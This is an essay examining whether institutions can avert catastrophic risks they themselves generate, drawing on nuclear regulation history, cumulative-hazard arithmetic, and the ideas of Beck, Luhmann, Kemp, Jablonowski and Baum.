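# Can institutions avert the catastrophic risks they create?

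## The problem and three ways to read it

A catastrophic risk is the chance of a harm so large and lasting that those affected get no second chance. The most extreme harms are human extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The usual examples of catastrophic risks are nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which all arise from the ordinary work of states, companies, laboratories and armies. These institutions also hold most of the power to reduce the risks, but it is an open question whether they can use it in time.

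The early history of American nuclear power is a small example of the problem. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already ran the country's nuclear weapons programme, to encourage a commercial nuclear industry and regulate its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work, has described these functions as in many respects "inseparable and incompatible". According to the NRC's *Our History*, critics in the 1960s charged that the AEC's safety rules were too lax. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave promotion and regulation to separate bodies.

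In that case, an agency spent twenty years judging the safety of an industry it had orders to grow, until Congress, a separate institution with different things to lose, ended the arrangement. But a reactor accident would not have ended civilisation, and Congress had two decades to notice the trouble. The same kind of repair may not work on a danger that could leave nobody to carry it out.

### The argument in steps

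Written out, the worry runs as follows.

1. The largest catastrophic risks arise from the ordinary work of existing institutions.
2. Only those institutions, or bodies that they set up, have the power to reduce the risks.
3. While they try, they remain subject to the same hazards.
4. So it is doubtful, or even impossible, that they will avoid catastrophe.

The self-referential problem is that anything that could start to reduce a catastrophic risk is itself a source of that risk, exposed to it, or a source of new risk. A "remedy" here is any law, organization, technology or change of conduct meant to reduce such a risk.

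The first premise is better supported on where the danger comes from than on how large it is. Nature alone seems to threaten humanity very little. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of survival, cites an estimate that natural causes carry an extinction risk below one in 870,000 per year, based on the record of large natural disasters and the survival of other mammals. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), an early survey of ways humanity could end, dates the first human-made existential risk to the first atomic bomb, when there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. People can also create dangers without malice. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice as pests and accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated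 ones.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In this model, the danger depends on the technology and also on market structure, resource constraints and the institutions that determine how effort is divided between speed and safety. However, the review *Extinction of the human species* concludes that human-made threats are far more uncertain than natural ones, and that it is unclear how plausible nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage are as causes of literal extinction, even where their other consequences strongly justify prevention. We can therefore use the first premise to identify whose work to examine, but not to conclude that the risk is high.

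The second premise looks safe, mostly because of the words "or bodies that they set up". Almost any new regulator, treaty organisation or safety institute gets its money and legal standing from an existing institution. But the same words weaken the argument, since a new body need not share the interests or location of the institution that set it up. The word "institutions" can also refer to different things at different steps of the argument. The AEC produced the problem and Congress acted on it. Because both are institutions, we can say either that institutions repaired their own mistake or that one institution repaired another's. The argument's circle closes neatly only if we treat all institutions as a single actor.

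### What "subject to the same hazards" can mean

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which contains three claims. We can separate them by imagining a government that keeps a nuclear arsenal and wants to lower the chance of nuclear war.

The problem may be a *conflict of interest*, in which the government gains from the activity that creates the risk it must reduce. Its generals build careers on the arsenal, its contractors get orders and its diplomats get leverage. Because the fault lies in motive, a solution has to change what people gain or move the decision to someone with different incentives. A separate regulator or liability for damage might do this. Replacing one regulator with three would achieve nothing if all three drew their budgets from the same industry.

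Suppose both sides sincerely want a disarmament treaty, but the talks will take ten years. In the sixth year, a false alarm starts a war that kills the negotiators and destroys the states they represent. We call this problem *exposure of the remedy*, meaning that the danger can disable the remedy before it has worked. More honesty would not have prevented this, but finishing sooner can help, as can putting the remedy where the danger cannot reach it. *Survival Strategies* (2008), a paper on the mathematics of long-term survival, gives similar advice for protecting important data, which is to copy it to a different model of hard drive and store it in an independent location, though such a location is hard to find when the danger covers the whole planet.

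The talks could also succeed, after which one side cheats and the other discovers that its arsenal had been preventing an attack. This is *remedy risk*, where the remedy brings a catastrophic risk of its own. Protecting against attack can also create a risk of accidental war. Bostrom notes that a state can sometimes gain by deliberately making its own control systems risky, so that its threats leave something to chance. *Can We Avoid Risk Dilemmas?*, a chapter of Jablonowski's (2007) book on precaution, describes choices of the form "doomed if we do, doomed if we don't". Neither better motives nor spare copies will resolve such a choice. One has to compare the risk that the remedy removes with the risk that it adds, and look for an alternative with a lower total. According to Jablonowski (2007), in *Summary and Conclusion (of Sorts)*, that search has to begin early in the planning of a technology,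 before circumstances force the choice.

One institution can have all three problems at once, which may be why they are easy to confuse. Evidence that a company earns money from a dangerous product is relevant to its motives, but has very little bearing on whether its safety team would survive the accident or whether the team's tools are themselves dangerous.

### Late and partial, or never

The conclusion also needs to be split into a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, institutions will reduce catastrophic risks late and only in part. In the strong version, the reduction cannot begin, because anything that could start it is already subject to the same problem.

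These premises do not establish the strong version. Conflict of interest would do so only if every body with any power over the danger gained more from it than it lost, and continued to. Some may, but the AEC's end shows that a legislature can turn against an arrangement it created. Exposure establishes only a chance of failure. Each year without war gives negotiators another year to work, so it is not settled in advance whether the war or the remedy will come first. Remedy risk would support the strong version if every available remedy added at least as much danger as it removed. That could be true of a particular danger, but a general argument can hardly establish it, because the remedies have to be examined individually.

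Even if the weak version is right, catastrophe may be unavoidable. In an earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that he wrote alone, Aschenbrenner found that it "may be impossible to avert an eventual existential catastrophe" when risk rises steeply with scale and the returns to research diminish rapidly. This differs from the claim that institutions cannot begin to reduce risk, because a society in that position may well start spending on safety, and may even delay the catastrophe, without preventing it. Whether a late and partial reduction in risk is enough depends on how late it comes and how large it is.

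### No second attempt

Institutions mostly improve after they fail. In 1979 about half of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, though there was no major release of dangerous radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it then put much more emphasis on operator training, emergency planning and the small equipment faults that can grow into severe accidents. Institutions usually escape the self-referential problem this way. A bad design leads to an accident, an inquiry follows, and the rules improve. This requires little of the institution beforehand, because even a regulator with poor motives and a poor grasp of the danger can learn from an accident that embarrasses it.

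Bostrom argues that a reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn, is "unworkable" for extinction because no one would remain to learn. He adds that the institutions, norms and security policies that grew out of experience with other dangers, such as earthquakes, epidemics and world wars, may not work for human extinction, which has never happened. A society would therefore have to foresee the threat and accept the burdens of preventing it without the disaster that normally prompts such action.

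The legal scholar Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, makes a similar argument about precaution. People often cite uncertainty as the reason to act early against a rare catastrophe, but he thinks the inability to learn from experience is a better reason. His title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which many users each have a reason to overuse a shared resource. Societies can learn to solve that problem through experience, according to the summary of his lecture in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* from CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. Rare global catastrophes don't give them that opportunity. Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, draws on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's idea of "learning to learn". He argues that repeated errors normally teach people good habits for handling a whole class of problems, as well as the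 answer to each one, so without errors they can survive, people don't form those habits either.

I think — no reader needs to accept all of this to see why the definition of catastrophe matters.

*Catastrophic Risk* (Stefánsson) compares several definitions of "catastrophe" from philosophers and economists. Some set a threshold of badness. Others look at concentration, so that a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death, although the expected number of deaths is the same. Still others require a harm that breaks sharply with the events before it. Defining a catastrophe as a harm that allows no second attempt is closest to the definition in *Precaution in Context* (Jablonowski, 2007), where a catastrophe is final and destroys the entity at risk. This definition identifies the feature that makes trial and error impossible.

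People can learn something about a catastrophe before it happens. Bostrom allows that milder versions of a disaster, such as the impacts of smaller meteors, help people estimate the chance of a large one. Near misses and contained accidents can help too. But Bostrom finds no precedent for most of the serious risks, and people can learn much from a small accident only if the large one would work in the same way.

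### Adding up the risk

How late is too late? To answer that, one needs two quantities. The *hazard rate* is the chance per year (or month) that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. It may come from a situation that lasts, such as standing arsenals (state risk), or from the step to a new technology (transition risk). The *cumulative hazard*, H, is the hazard rate summed over time. To survive a century one has to survive every short stretch of it, so the chances of surviving each stretch multiply, and the product comes to e^(−H). The probability of catastrophe is what remains:

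P = 1 − e^(−H)

The cumulative hazard H is not a probability and can exceed 1. Over a short interval, H nearly equals the probability of catastrophe, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, explains. Over long intervals, H can be much larger than the probability. A calculation in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) starts from a scenario with a 75% probability of catastrophe, which corresponds to an H of log 4, or about 1.39. If safety research halved the hazard at every moment of that scenario, H would fall to log 2 and the probability would fall to 50%, rather than to 37.5%, which is half the original probability.

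Suppose, purely for illustration, that the hazard rate is 0.5% a year. If it stays there for 200 years, H is 1 and the probability of catastrophe is about 63%. If it stays there forever, catastrophe is eventually certain. A good record so far would be weak evidence of safety, because even at this rate a society has a 67% chance of getting through its first eighty years unharmed.

Suppose instead that a remedy takes hold at once and the hazard halves every 25 years. Some risk remains in every future year, but the total, H, is finite. It comes to 0.005 × 25 / ln 2, or about 0.18, so the probability of catastrophe over all future time is about 16.5%. *Survival Strategies* expresses such totals as the number of years at the starting risk that would add up to the same amount, which here is about 36 years.

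If the same remedy works at the same speed but starts 50 years late, the delay adds 0.25 to H, bringing it to 0.43, and the probability rises to about 35%. More of the danger now comes from those 50 years than from all the time afterwards. A remedy that started at once but worked half as fast, halving the hazard every 50 years, would result in a lower probability, about 30%.

Delay adds to the risk, but only by a limited amount. A reduction that stops partway is worse in the long run. If the hazard falls to a tenth of its starting value and stays there, the average wait for catastrophe grows from 200 years to 2,000, but catastrophe is still certain eventually. Even a hazard that falls forever may fall too slowly. If it drops to half its starting value after 25 years, a quarter after 75 and an eighth after 175, with each halving taking twice as long as the last, the hazard summed over time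 grows without limit. Catastrophe is then certain eventually, though its probability is only about 24% after 200 years and 53% after 10,000. People who care mainly about the next two centuries could reasonably prefer this path to a faster decline that begins much later.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that humanity has a positive probability of surviving indefinitely if and only if the cumulative hazard is finite, which means, roughly, that the world must be on course to grow ever safer. They apply this condition to human-made risk and set natural extinction aside, since no policy they model reduces natural risk to zero. Nobody knows the actual hazard rate for nuclear war or AI, so we cannot use the formula to calculate our chance of survival. But it turns the self-referential problem into a more tractable question: what can start the fall in the hazard rate, when, and will the fall continue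 far enough?

People have given five main answers. The bleakest is that institutions cannot remove the dangers they create, because the behavior that creates the risk also shapes every attempt to reduce it. Others hold that society must give up the dangerous activities themselves. Jablonowski (2007) argues in *Risk Avoidance* that partial solutions do not properly deal with catastrophe. A third group thinks growth and technology can reduce the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) calculate in the newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that the rate of technological growth with the least risk is typically above zero and may be high. Advocates of a world authority think that only a body above the competing states and companies can hold all of them to the same limits. The last view is that people can build institutions that check one another, so that work on reducing the risk can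 start even if every institution still has the problem.

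## The view that institutions cannot repair the dangers they produce

The German sociologists Ulrich Beck and Niklas Luhmann made the structural case for this view in the mid-1980s, around the time of the Chernobyl reactor accident. They thought the dangers would keep coming even if everyone did their job well, whereas critics of dangerous institutions usually blame greed or carelessness, which new staff or stricter laws might cure. In a 1985 lecture, published in Spanish as *¿Puede la sociedad moderna evitar los peligros ecológicos?* (2016), Luhmann remarked that nobody has to be antisocial to ruin a society, and that catastrophe may come because people are too social.

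### Organised irresponsibility

In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the first chapter of *Risk Society* (1986), Beck contrasts modern hazards with the filth of a medieval city. The filth came from too little sanitation, so more technology could cure it. Pesticide residues and radioactive waste come from industries working as intended, so more industry of the same kind brings more of the hazard. *Living in the world risk society* (Beck 2006), a lecture at the London School of Economics, gives the example of CFCs, a family of coolants. About 45 years passed between their discovery and 1974, when the chemists Rowland and Molina proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer. Even an honest manufacturer and a strict inspector would have approved the first refrigerator that used them, because nobody could have suspected the harm.

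Insurers, judges and safety engineers developed their methods for harms like the factory accident, which happens in one place, on one day, to identifiable people whom money can at least partly compensate. Beck thinks these methods fail when the effects cross borders and generations, nobody can calculate their size in advance, and no payment could undo them. He goes too far when he writes that nuclear plants are not privately insurable, since American operators buy private insurance. But that insurance has a limit, and a severe accident could cost far more.

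Even routine measurements can hide a danger. In 1985, West Germany's council of environmental experts reported that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average", though the next sentence of its report mentioned dangerous concentrations of lead in some children living near industrial plants. Beck replies that two men with two apples have one each on average, even if one man eats both. Experts also tend to assess pollutants singly, though people eat, drink and breathe them together, and many insignificant doses can add up to a significant one. These examples show bad practice more than limits on what can be known, because experts can measure the children near the plants and test the mixtures. For the worst accidents, Beck rejects calculating the risk altogether, arguing that any probability is too large if one accident means annihilation. Taken literally, this would forbid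 every activity that carries any chance of annihilation, and it doesn't help anyone choose between two such activities.

Responsibility for the harm is also hard to assign. In Beck's example of contaminated farmland, the farmer spreads the fertiliser, but European farm rules push him into intensive production. Chemical companies sell the toxic products, but they have licences. The authorities grant those licences with the support of scientists, and neither the officials nor the scientists farm the land. Beck finds "general complicity" and a "general lack of responsibility" in this arrangement, which he calls *organised irresponsibility*. The irresponsibility is organised in the sense that it results from rules that people follow.

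In *World at Risk*, a 2008 lecture, Beck uses the term "relations of definition" for the rules that settle who has to prove a danger, what counts as proof, who may demand information and who pays compensation. Suppose twenty plants each emit a twentieth of a pollutant, and a court will award damages only if a sick resident shows that a particular plant probably caused her illness. Each operator can correctly reply that the odds are nineteen to one against his plant being the cause. She loses all twenty cases, although nobody doubts that the pollutant made her ill.

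Institutions still promise safety because the public expects it. In the 2006 lecture, Beck describes science, the state, business and the military as trying to "anticipate what cannot be anticipated". Ministers suspected of tolerating a risk jump into rivers or feed their children hamburgers to prove that all is well, and the next accident then does more damage to public trust. Beck regards the Iraq War as partly an attempt to keep weapons of mass destruction from reaching terrorists, when nobody could know whether they would, which would make the war a case of remedy risk. He concludes that scientists, governments and armed forces now contribute to the problem people expect them to solve.

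Beck's account adds reasons for failure that the three readings of the self-referential problem don't cover. A regulator might have no stake in the industry, work beyond the reach of the danger and do no harm, and still fail because it measures the wrong thing or can hold nobody liable. But a legislature can rewrite the rules of proof and liability. In the example of the twenty plants, it could make each operator pay a twentieth of the damages.

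### Luhmann's society without a centre

Luhmann's argument leaves less room for that kind of reform. An academy of sciences had asked him to lecture on whether modern society could adjust to ecological dangers. According to *Beyond Ecological Crisis* (Bergthaller, 2018), he answered no and then expanded the lecture into a book, *Ecological Communication*. *Environmental law and systems theory* (Buitendag, 2025) finds that the book had relatively little effect on environmental debate in English, despite good reviews.

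For Luhmann, society consists of communication. Arsenic in the blood is a biochemical fact and fury about it is a psychological one, but neither has any social effect until somebody communicates it in a form others can respond to. He calls this capacity to respond "resonance". Bergthaller illustrates the term with a singer who shatters a wine glass by hitting the note at which it vibrates, though the same note does nothing to a brick.

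In modern societies, most consequential communication takes place in what Luhmann calls *function systems*, such as the economy, law, science and politics. Each has a *code*, a pair of opposites. *Niklas Luhmann's Communicative Systems Theory Framework*, a commentary on the book, lists these as paying or not paying in the economy, legal or illegal in law, true or false in science, and government or opposition in politics. None of the codes has a third value for "dangerous to the environment". A danger can affect a system's decisions only through Luhmann's *programs*, the conditions that determine which side of the code applies to a case, such as statutes in law and theories in science. People can revise the programs, but the code stays as it is.

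Suppose a plant releases a vapour that slowly causes cancer in the people who live nearby. A resident who falls ill feels pain, but as Bergthaller points out, people connect a cancer with a chemical only if they have already learned of the link from the media. So scientists must first establish the link. Epidemiologists compare cancer rates near the plant with rates elsewhere, but a small town may have so few cases that for years they cannot tell a real effect from chance. Once they can, they have a true finding, but publishing it does not stop the emission.

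A judge needs a limit to decide whether an emission is legal. If the danger rises gradually with the dose, there is no obvious natural place to draw the line, so somebody has to pick a number. Luhmann thinks this makes environmental law more arbitrary. He mentions children's pyjamas that offer a clear advantage but carry a very small chance of causing cancer, and asks which legal principle could settle the matter. Once the limit is set, an emission just below it is legal even if it harms the neighbours.

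The owners of the plant respond to the vapour when it changes what they pay or earn. A filter costs money, and so do fines and lost customers. If the people who fall ill have no claim against the company, their illness doesn't appear in its accounts. The governing party cares whether the vapour will lose it votes. The plant may employ a tenth of the town, while most of the cancers will appear after the next election.

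Everyone in this story may have acted sensibly, and the residents may still be breathing the vapour. Luhmann attributes this to modern society having no top or centre from which anyone could combine the four answers. One function system also cannot do the work of another. In a passage that Bergthaller quotes, he writes that in a government crisis "science cannot help out with truths". A body that claimed to speak for all of society would be only one more part of it. Luhmann does not propose to undo this specialisation, because he credits it with modern society's ability to learn and to get things done.

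The response to a danger can also be too strong. If a cancer scare leads ministers to ban the vapour overnight, the company may switch to a chemical that nobody has studied. Luhmann argues that small events in one function system can have enormous effects in another, and that nobody controls these effects centrally. He therefore considers a catastrophic development probable in the long run. But he does not estimate the probability, and he bases his claim on the general structure of society rather than on a record of past catastrophes.

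### A shared cause or a few producers

Daniel Schmachtenberger, an American writer on risks to civilisation, argues that it is a mistake to treat the dangers separately. On his website, Civilization Emerging, he attributes almost all catastrophic risks to the same "generator functions", meaning underlying causes that keep producing new dangers. His examples include perverse incentives, broken feedback loops, and win-lose rivalry that becomes more dangerous as technology advances. On this view, enormous investment may slow individual risks, but catastrophe is inevitable unless people change the underlying causes.

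Rivalry is the clearest example. Two states that fear each other may both build a weapon that neither wants. A treaty that bans the weapon does not remove the fear, so the states move their money and engineers to the next weapon. Suppose there are ten dangers, each with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, and people eliminate one at the end of every decade. If no new dangers appear, the cumulative hazard over a century is 0.55, which gives a probability of catastrophe of about 42%, and no dangers remain after that. If rivalry produces a new danger each time one is eliminated, the hazard rate stays at 1% a year. The probability over the century is then about 63%, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

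The argument depends on how fast new dangers arrive. If people remove dangers faster than new ones appear, repairing them one at a time can work, though perhaps too slowly. Civilization Emerging gives no evidence about this rate. Its list of risks also includes volcanoes, solar storms and asteroids, which perverse incentives do not create, even if fragile infrastructure makes their effects worse. Dangers with a common cause may still need different remedies. Military rivalry between states and price competition between fertiliser makers both involve winners and losers, but arms inspections can address only the military rivalry.

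Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at CSER, agrees that the great risks share a source, but he traces it to particular groups. CSER's *Agents of doom* quotes his description of the source as "secretive, unchecked, power". The Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime* reports his claim that only a very small number of wealthy and powerful groups produce nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. He blames the military-industrial complex, big tech and the fossil fuel industry, not humanity as a whole or human nature. Mongabay's *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025), which introduces a podcast with him, applies the same explanation to the past 12,000 years, saying that small elites hoarded land and other resources while societies collapsed around them.

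If Kemp is right, reformers know whom to regulate, and a company that points to the complexity of the system is making an excuse. His claim fits some dangers better than others. Nine states hold all the world's nuclear weapons, so only those nine would have to disarm. Fossil fuel companies are also identifiable, but billions of people burn what they sell, and if one producer stops, another may supply its customers. Kemp (2023) writes that climate change is hard to disentangle from the other pressures on the planet, though a few companies could still be to blame for several of those pressures. His claim would fit engineered pathogens least well if cheap tools brought them within reach of many small laboratories. Civilization Emerging counts such decentralised technology, which nobody can monitor, among the most serious problems.

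Kemp lists the groups to regulate, but by his own account nobody checks them, and knowing whom to regulate does not give anyone the power to do it. Still, one could test his view against Schmachtenberger's by watching what happens when a single producer of a danger stops. If a rival soon takes over its work and the danger stays the same, rivalry was the deeper cause. If the danger falls and stays lower, the producer mattered, and reformers could make progress by dealing with one producer at a time.

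### From "no steering" to "no repair"

Luhmann's plausible premise that nobody steers society as a whole does not imply that society cannot repair the dangers it produces. Suppose that the epidemiologists in the example do establish that the vapour causes cancer. Legislators who want to keep their seats lower the legal limit. The owners find that a filter costs less than the fines, so they buy one. The emission falls, though each of them has acted within one function system and for that system's own reasons.

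*Ecological Communication* itself allows for this. Pratschke and Di Stasi's (2019) reading notes, *Luhmann, N. Ecological Comunication, 1989 (1986) Parte 1*, quote Luhmann on legal rules that force the economy to react even where it would do better "following its own ideas". In another excerpt, he says function systems have to work together in practically all cases.

Institutions have made some repairs of this kind. Looking back after thirty years, Bergthaller lists environmental laws, political platforms for ecological reform, prices that reflect some ecological costs, and new branches of science. He grants that these changes have often had significant positive effects. He still thinks the record supports Luhmann, who expected such responses to occur and to fall short. But the theory doesn't specify how large a response would be enough, so almost any record short of complete success would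 seem to confirm it. The record does count against the strong version of the argument, which holds that institutions cannot even begin to reduce risk. So does Beck's example of the coolants, since governments later phased out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol.

A central authority might help less than expected, because its officials would rely on the same epidemiologists for their findings and would themselves need oversight.

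Luhmann can fairly claim that nothing guarantees institutions will repair the dangers they produce. Bergthaller compares society to a group of species that evolve together, none of which controls the process. Luhmann adds that a system can be badly adapted to its surroundings as long as it keeps reproducing itself. Unsteered species sometimes adapt and sometimes die out, so we cannot predict either outcome from the lack of steering.

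It matters more whether people have anything to respond to in time. The plant in the example made people ill, and epidemiologists could count them and lawyers could represent them. If a danger harms nobody until it harms everybody, courts have no plaintiffs beforehand and companies have no damages to pay. Any response then depends almost entirely on scientists modelling the danger and voters fearing it. The structural argument is much more convincing for dangers of this sort than for toxic emissions.

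### Politics outside official institutions

Beck did not think the situation hopeless. In *Risk Society* he describes a "boomerang effect", in which hazards sooner or later reach the people who produce or profit from them. Fallout harms the rich as well as the poor, and pollution can destroy the value of property. Public disputes about risk also politicize decisions that managers used to make privately, such as how to design a product or equip a plant.

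By 2006, Beck saw residents protesting against every new power plant and international campaign groups examining every new oil field. He called the consumer a "sleeping giant" that such disputes could wake. He thought a global risk could "tear away the facades of organized irresponsibility" once the public recognised it. But he also thought no player could win alone, so he wanted campaigners to form alliances with states.

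Luhmann was more sceptical about protest. He agreed that the Greens had every right to complain, but thought that protest movements communicate mainly through fear. Nobody can refute a person who says she is afraid, and courts and scientists have no procedure for dealing with her fear, so the function systems respond only weakly. This underrates protesters, who bring lawsuits, boycott products and stand for election, so that judges, companies and governing parties have to respond to their fears. The German Greens are themselves a party that grew out of protest movements.

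Beck supports his hope with many examples from the aftermath of disasters. Television pictures of Hurricane Katrina showed Americans the poverty in their own country, and two earthquakes helped to reconcile Greece and Turkey. Nobody could learn in this way from a disaster that left no survivors. Beck does argue that expecting a catastrophe is enough to make people act, and the protests against plants that have not had an accident support him. But he also warns that frightened citizens often put security before freedom, and may come to accept torture or preventive war. Public pressure could then create dangers as well as reduce them.

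Other scholars doubt that the risk society is as new as Beck claims when he dates its beginning to the late 1960s. In *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner and colleagues, 2011), the historian Lawrence Culver points to the Cold War, when many people feared that a nuclear exchange could destroy civilisation at any moment and schoolchildren practised hiding under their desks. That danger, too, came from the success of institutions, since the United States and the Soviet Union had built their power by mobilising for the Second World War. The two states and their allies also tried to contain it through treaties on the number and type of weapons and efforts to prevent an accidental war. Scambler (2018), in *Sociological Theorists*, agrees that Beck exaggerates the break with the past. He adds that supposedly global threats will harm Bangladesh far more than richer countries, so the boomerang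 effect gives the people who cause these threats less reason to prevent them.

If the break is smaller than Beck thought, earlier repairs are relevant evidence, and he describes one. In remarks printed by Culver and colleagues, he recalls that people in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries held an injured factory worker responsible for his own accident. Insurance later gave them a way to handle such conflicts without first deciding who was at fault. Institutions thereby changed what Beck calls the relations of definition. But they had many accidents to learn from, and after each one there were people left to argue about who should pay.

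## The view that the dangerous activities must be given up

After more than thirty years as a risk manager, Mark Jablonowski concluded in *Managing High-Stakes Risk* (2009) that society should avoid activities that could destroy it, because it would have no second chance to manage them better. Insurers could handle factory accidents because there were enough of them to predict. A company that covers 100,000 workers does not know who will be hurt next year, but it knows roughly how many will be and can set its premiums to match. The dangers that concern Jablonowski, including pollution, fragile financial systems and war, do not occur in such numbers.

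### Averages and worst cases

The usual way to judge a gamble is by its expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This is a good guide for someone who can take many gambles. Jablonowski (2005), in *High-Risk Decisions When Probabilities Are Unknown (or Irrelevant)*, doubts that it works for rare and ruinous losses, because information about their probability is scarce and may be useless for deciding what to do.

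Suppose a technology makes a society's wealth grow by 5% a year instead of 2%, but brings a 1% chance each year of destroying the society. If 1,000 such societies adopt it, about 366 will be left after a century, each roughly 131 times as rich as at the start. Average wealth across all 1,000, counting the destroyed ones as zero, will have grown 48-fold, against sevenfold without the technology. By this measure the technology is an excellent bet, but any single society that adopts it has a 63% chance of being destroyed within the century.

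A defender of expected value could reply that wealth is the wrong thing to average. If we also counted the lives and centuries that the destroyed societies lost, the technology might look like a terrible bet. So the example does not refute expected value itself. Jablonowski's stronger point is that nobody knows what probability to assign to an event that has never happened.

He therefore uses the *minimax* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the worst outcome is destruction with the technology and slow growth without it, which means refusing the technology. The answer would be the same if the chance of destruction were one in a billion, because the rule does not use probabilities. This helps when nobody knows the probabilities, but taken literally the rule is useless, since any option could conceivably end in disaster.

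So the rule needs a threshold. Jablonowski (2009), in *The Notion of a Naturally Risk-Free Existence*, grants that the laws of physics make zero risk impossible and aims instead for a level compatible with the natural background. A possible disaster counts against an option only if the option raises the risk above that level. He calls this boundary "fuzzy" because people can know such risks only approximately.

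The threshold would have to apply to all human activities together, because a hundred activities that each added as much risk as nature does would leave society with about a hundred times the natural risk. It is also unclear how low the natural risk is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of less than one in 870,000 per year, but *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) finds flaws in the argument that natural hazards must be insignificant because humanity has survived them so far. The risk of a natural catastrophe may be much larger than earlier studies found. If so, returning to natural levels of risk would be less safe than it sounds, and people might need some advanced technology to protect themselves from nature.

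### Why small risks are not small enough

Jablonowski rejects partial solutions because "in the long run, there is no long run". Even a 1% annual chance of catastrophe comes to about 63% over a century, and making the activity ten times safer only postpones the problem.

| Chance of catastrophe per year | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
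| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), the risk theorist Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors make the same argument about "ruin", a loss from which there is no recovery. They point out that each small gamble looks reasonable by itself, and that someone who survives it has the same reason to take the next one. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

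This overstates the case, because the cumulative hazard stays finite if the risk keeps falling fast enough. Even the natural risk in the bottom row would add up to a probability of about 68% over a million years, so Jablonowski's own target is also a partial solution, though it lasts far longer.

Partial measures can also reduce the risk while a society works toward a complete one. Suppose a society needs 50 years to give up an activity with a 1% annual risk of catastrophe. If it does nothing else, it has a 39% chance of catastrophe before it finishes. If it first makes the activity ten times safer, the chance is about 5%.

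### Risk dilemmas

A stricter standard rules out more options, so it produces more *risk dilemmas*, Jablonowski's term for choices in which both acting and refraining threaten catastrophe. *Finding Alternatives to Risk* (Jablonowski 2007) attributes these dilemmas to the world rather than to a defect in the rule. But a person facing one still has to choose, and minimax does not rank the options if their worst outcomes are equally bad.

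Stratospheric geoengineering could create a dilemma of this sort. It would cool the planet by putting particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, explains that the particles would fall out within about five or ten years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic interrupted this work, temperatures would rise rapidly towards the level they would have reached without it, and farmers might not know which crops to plant. Baum thinks that this second disaster, striking people already weakened by the first, could lead to human extinction.

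A society that has not started geoengineering can refuse to start. But if it has used geoengineering for decades while emissions rose, stopping abruptly would cause sudden warming, and continuing would leave it at risk of that warming. It could phase the programme out slowly, but it would remain at risk until the phase-out ended.

Jablonowski's early search for alternatives is meant to keep a society out of this position. In *Planning for a Safer Future*, Jablonowski (2009) wants planning that "fails safe", meaning that if people cannot find a safe way to make some kind of progress, they wait until they can. His method is *backcasting*, in which planners describe a safe future and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. To have a stable climate in 2060 without geoengineering, for instance, they might work out which power stations must close by 2050, which replacements must be ready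 by 2040 and what research must begin now. Baum lists technologies that could serve as alternatives, including sustainable design and nuclear fusion power, which he thinks promise large benefits without a significant risk of catastrophe.

People who plan early can still pick the wrong alternative. CFCs, the coolants in Beck's example, replaced poisonous or flammable gases, so they seemed clearly safer at the time. Jablonowski's method works best where people understand the danger well enough to recognise a safer option.

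### When refusing is also costly

Sometimes nobody can find a good alternative. Baum uses the term "great downside dilemma" for the choice of whether to use a technology that could greatly improve life but might destroy civilisation. He compares it to deciding whether to play Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but a poor person with an illness that the money could cure might reasonably play. Under minimax, that person should refuse too, unless life without the money is as bad as death.

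Baum's two historical examples differ in how much people would have lost by refusing to go ahead. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists thought it extremely unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but in their report they still described further work on the question as "highly desirable". The test went ahead because the United States was at war and hoped the bomb would spare it an invasion of Japan. In 1974, astronomers used the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message towards stars 25,000 light years away, without knowing whether any aliens who received it would be friendly. No reply can arrive for about 50,000 years, so the senders could not learn from the result. They also had no pressing need to send it. People would lose very little by giving up such messages, so renunciation is attractive even if the danger is remote.

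Refusing geoengineering could do far more harm. Baum describes possible warming that would at times make much of the world's land too hot and humid for humans to survive without air conditioning. A society heading for such a future takes a grave risk whether or not it uses geoengineering. Advocates of growth claim that stagnation is dangerous in general. Jablonowski could reply that governments should have cut emissions decades ago, but that does not help a government that has to decide now.

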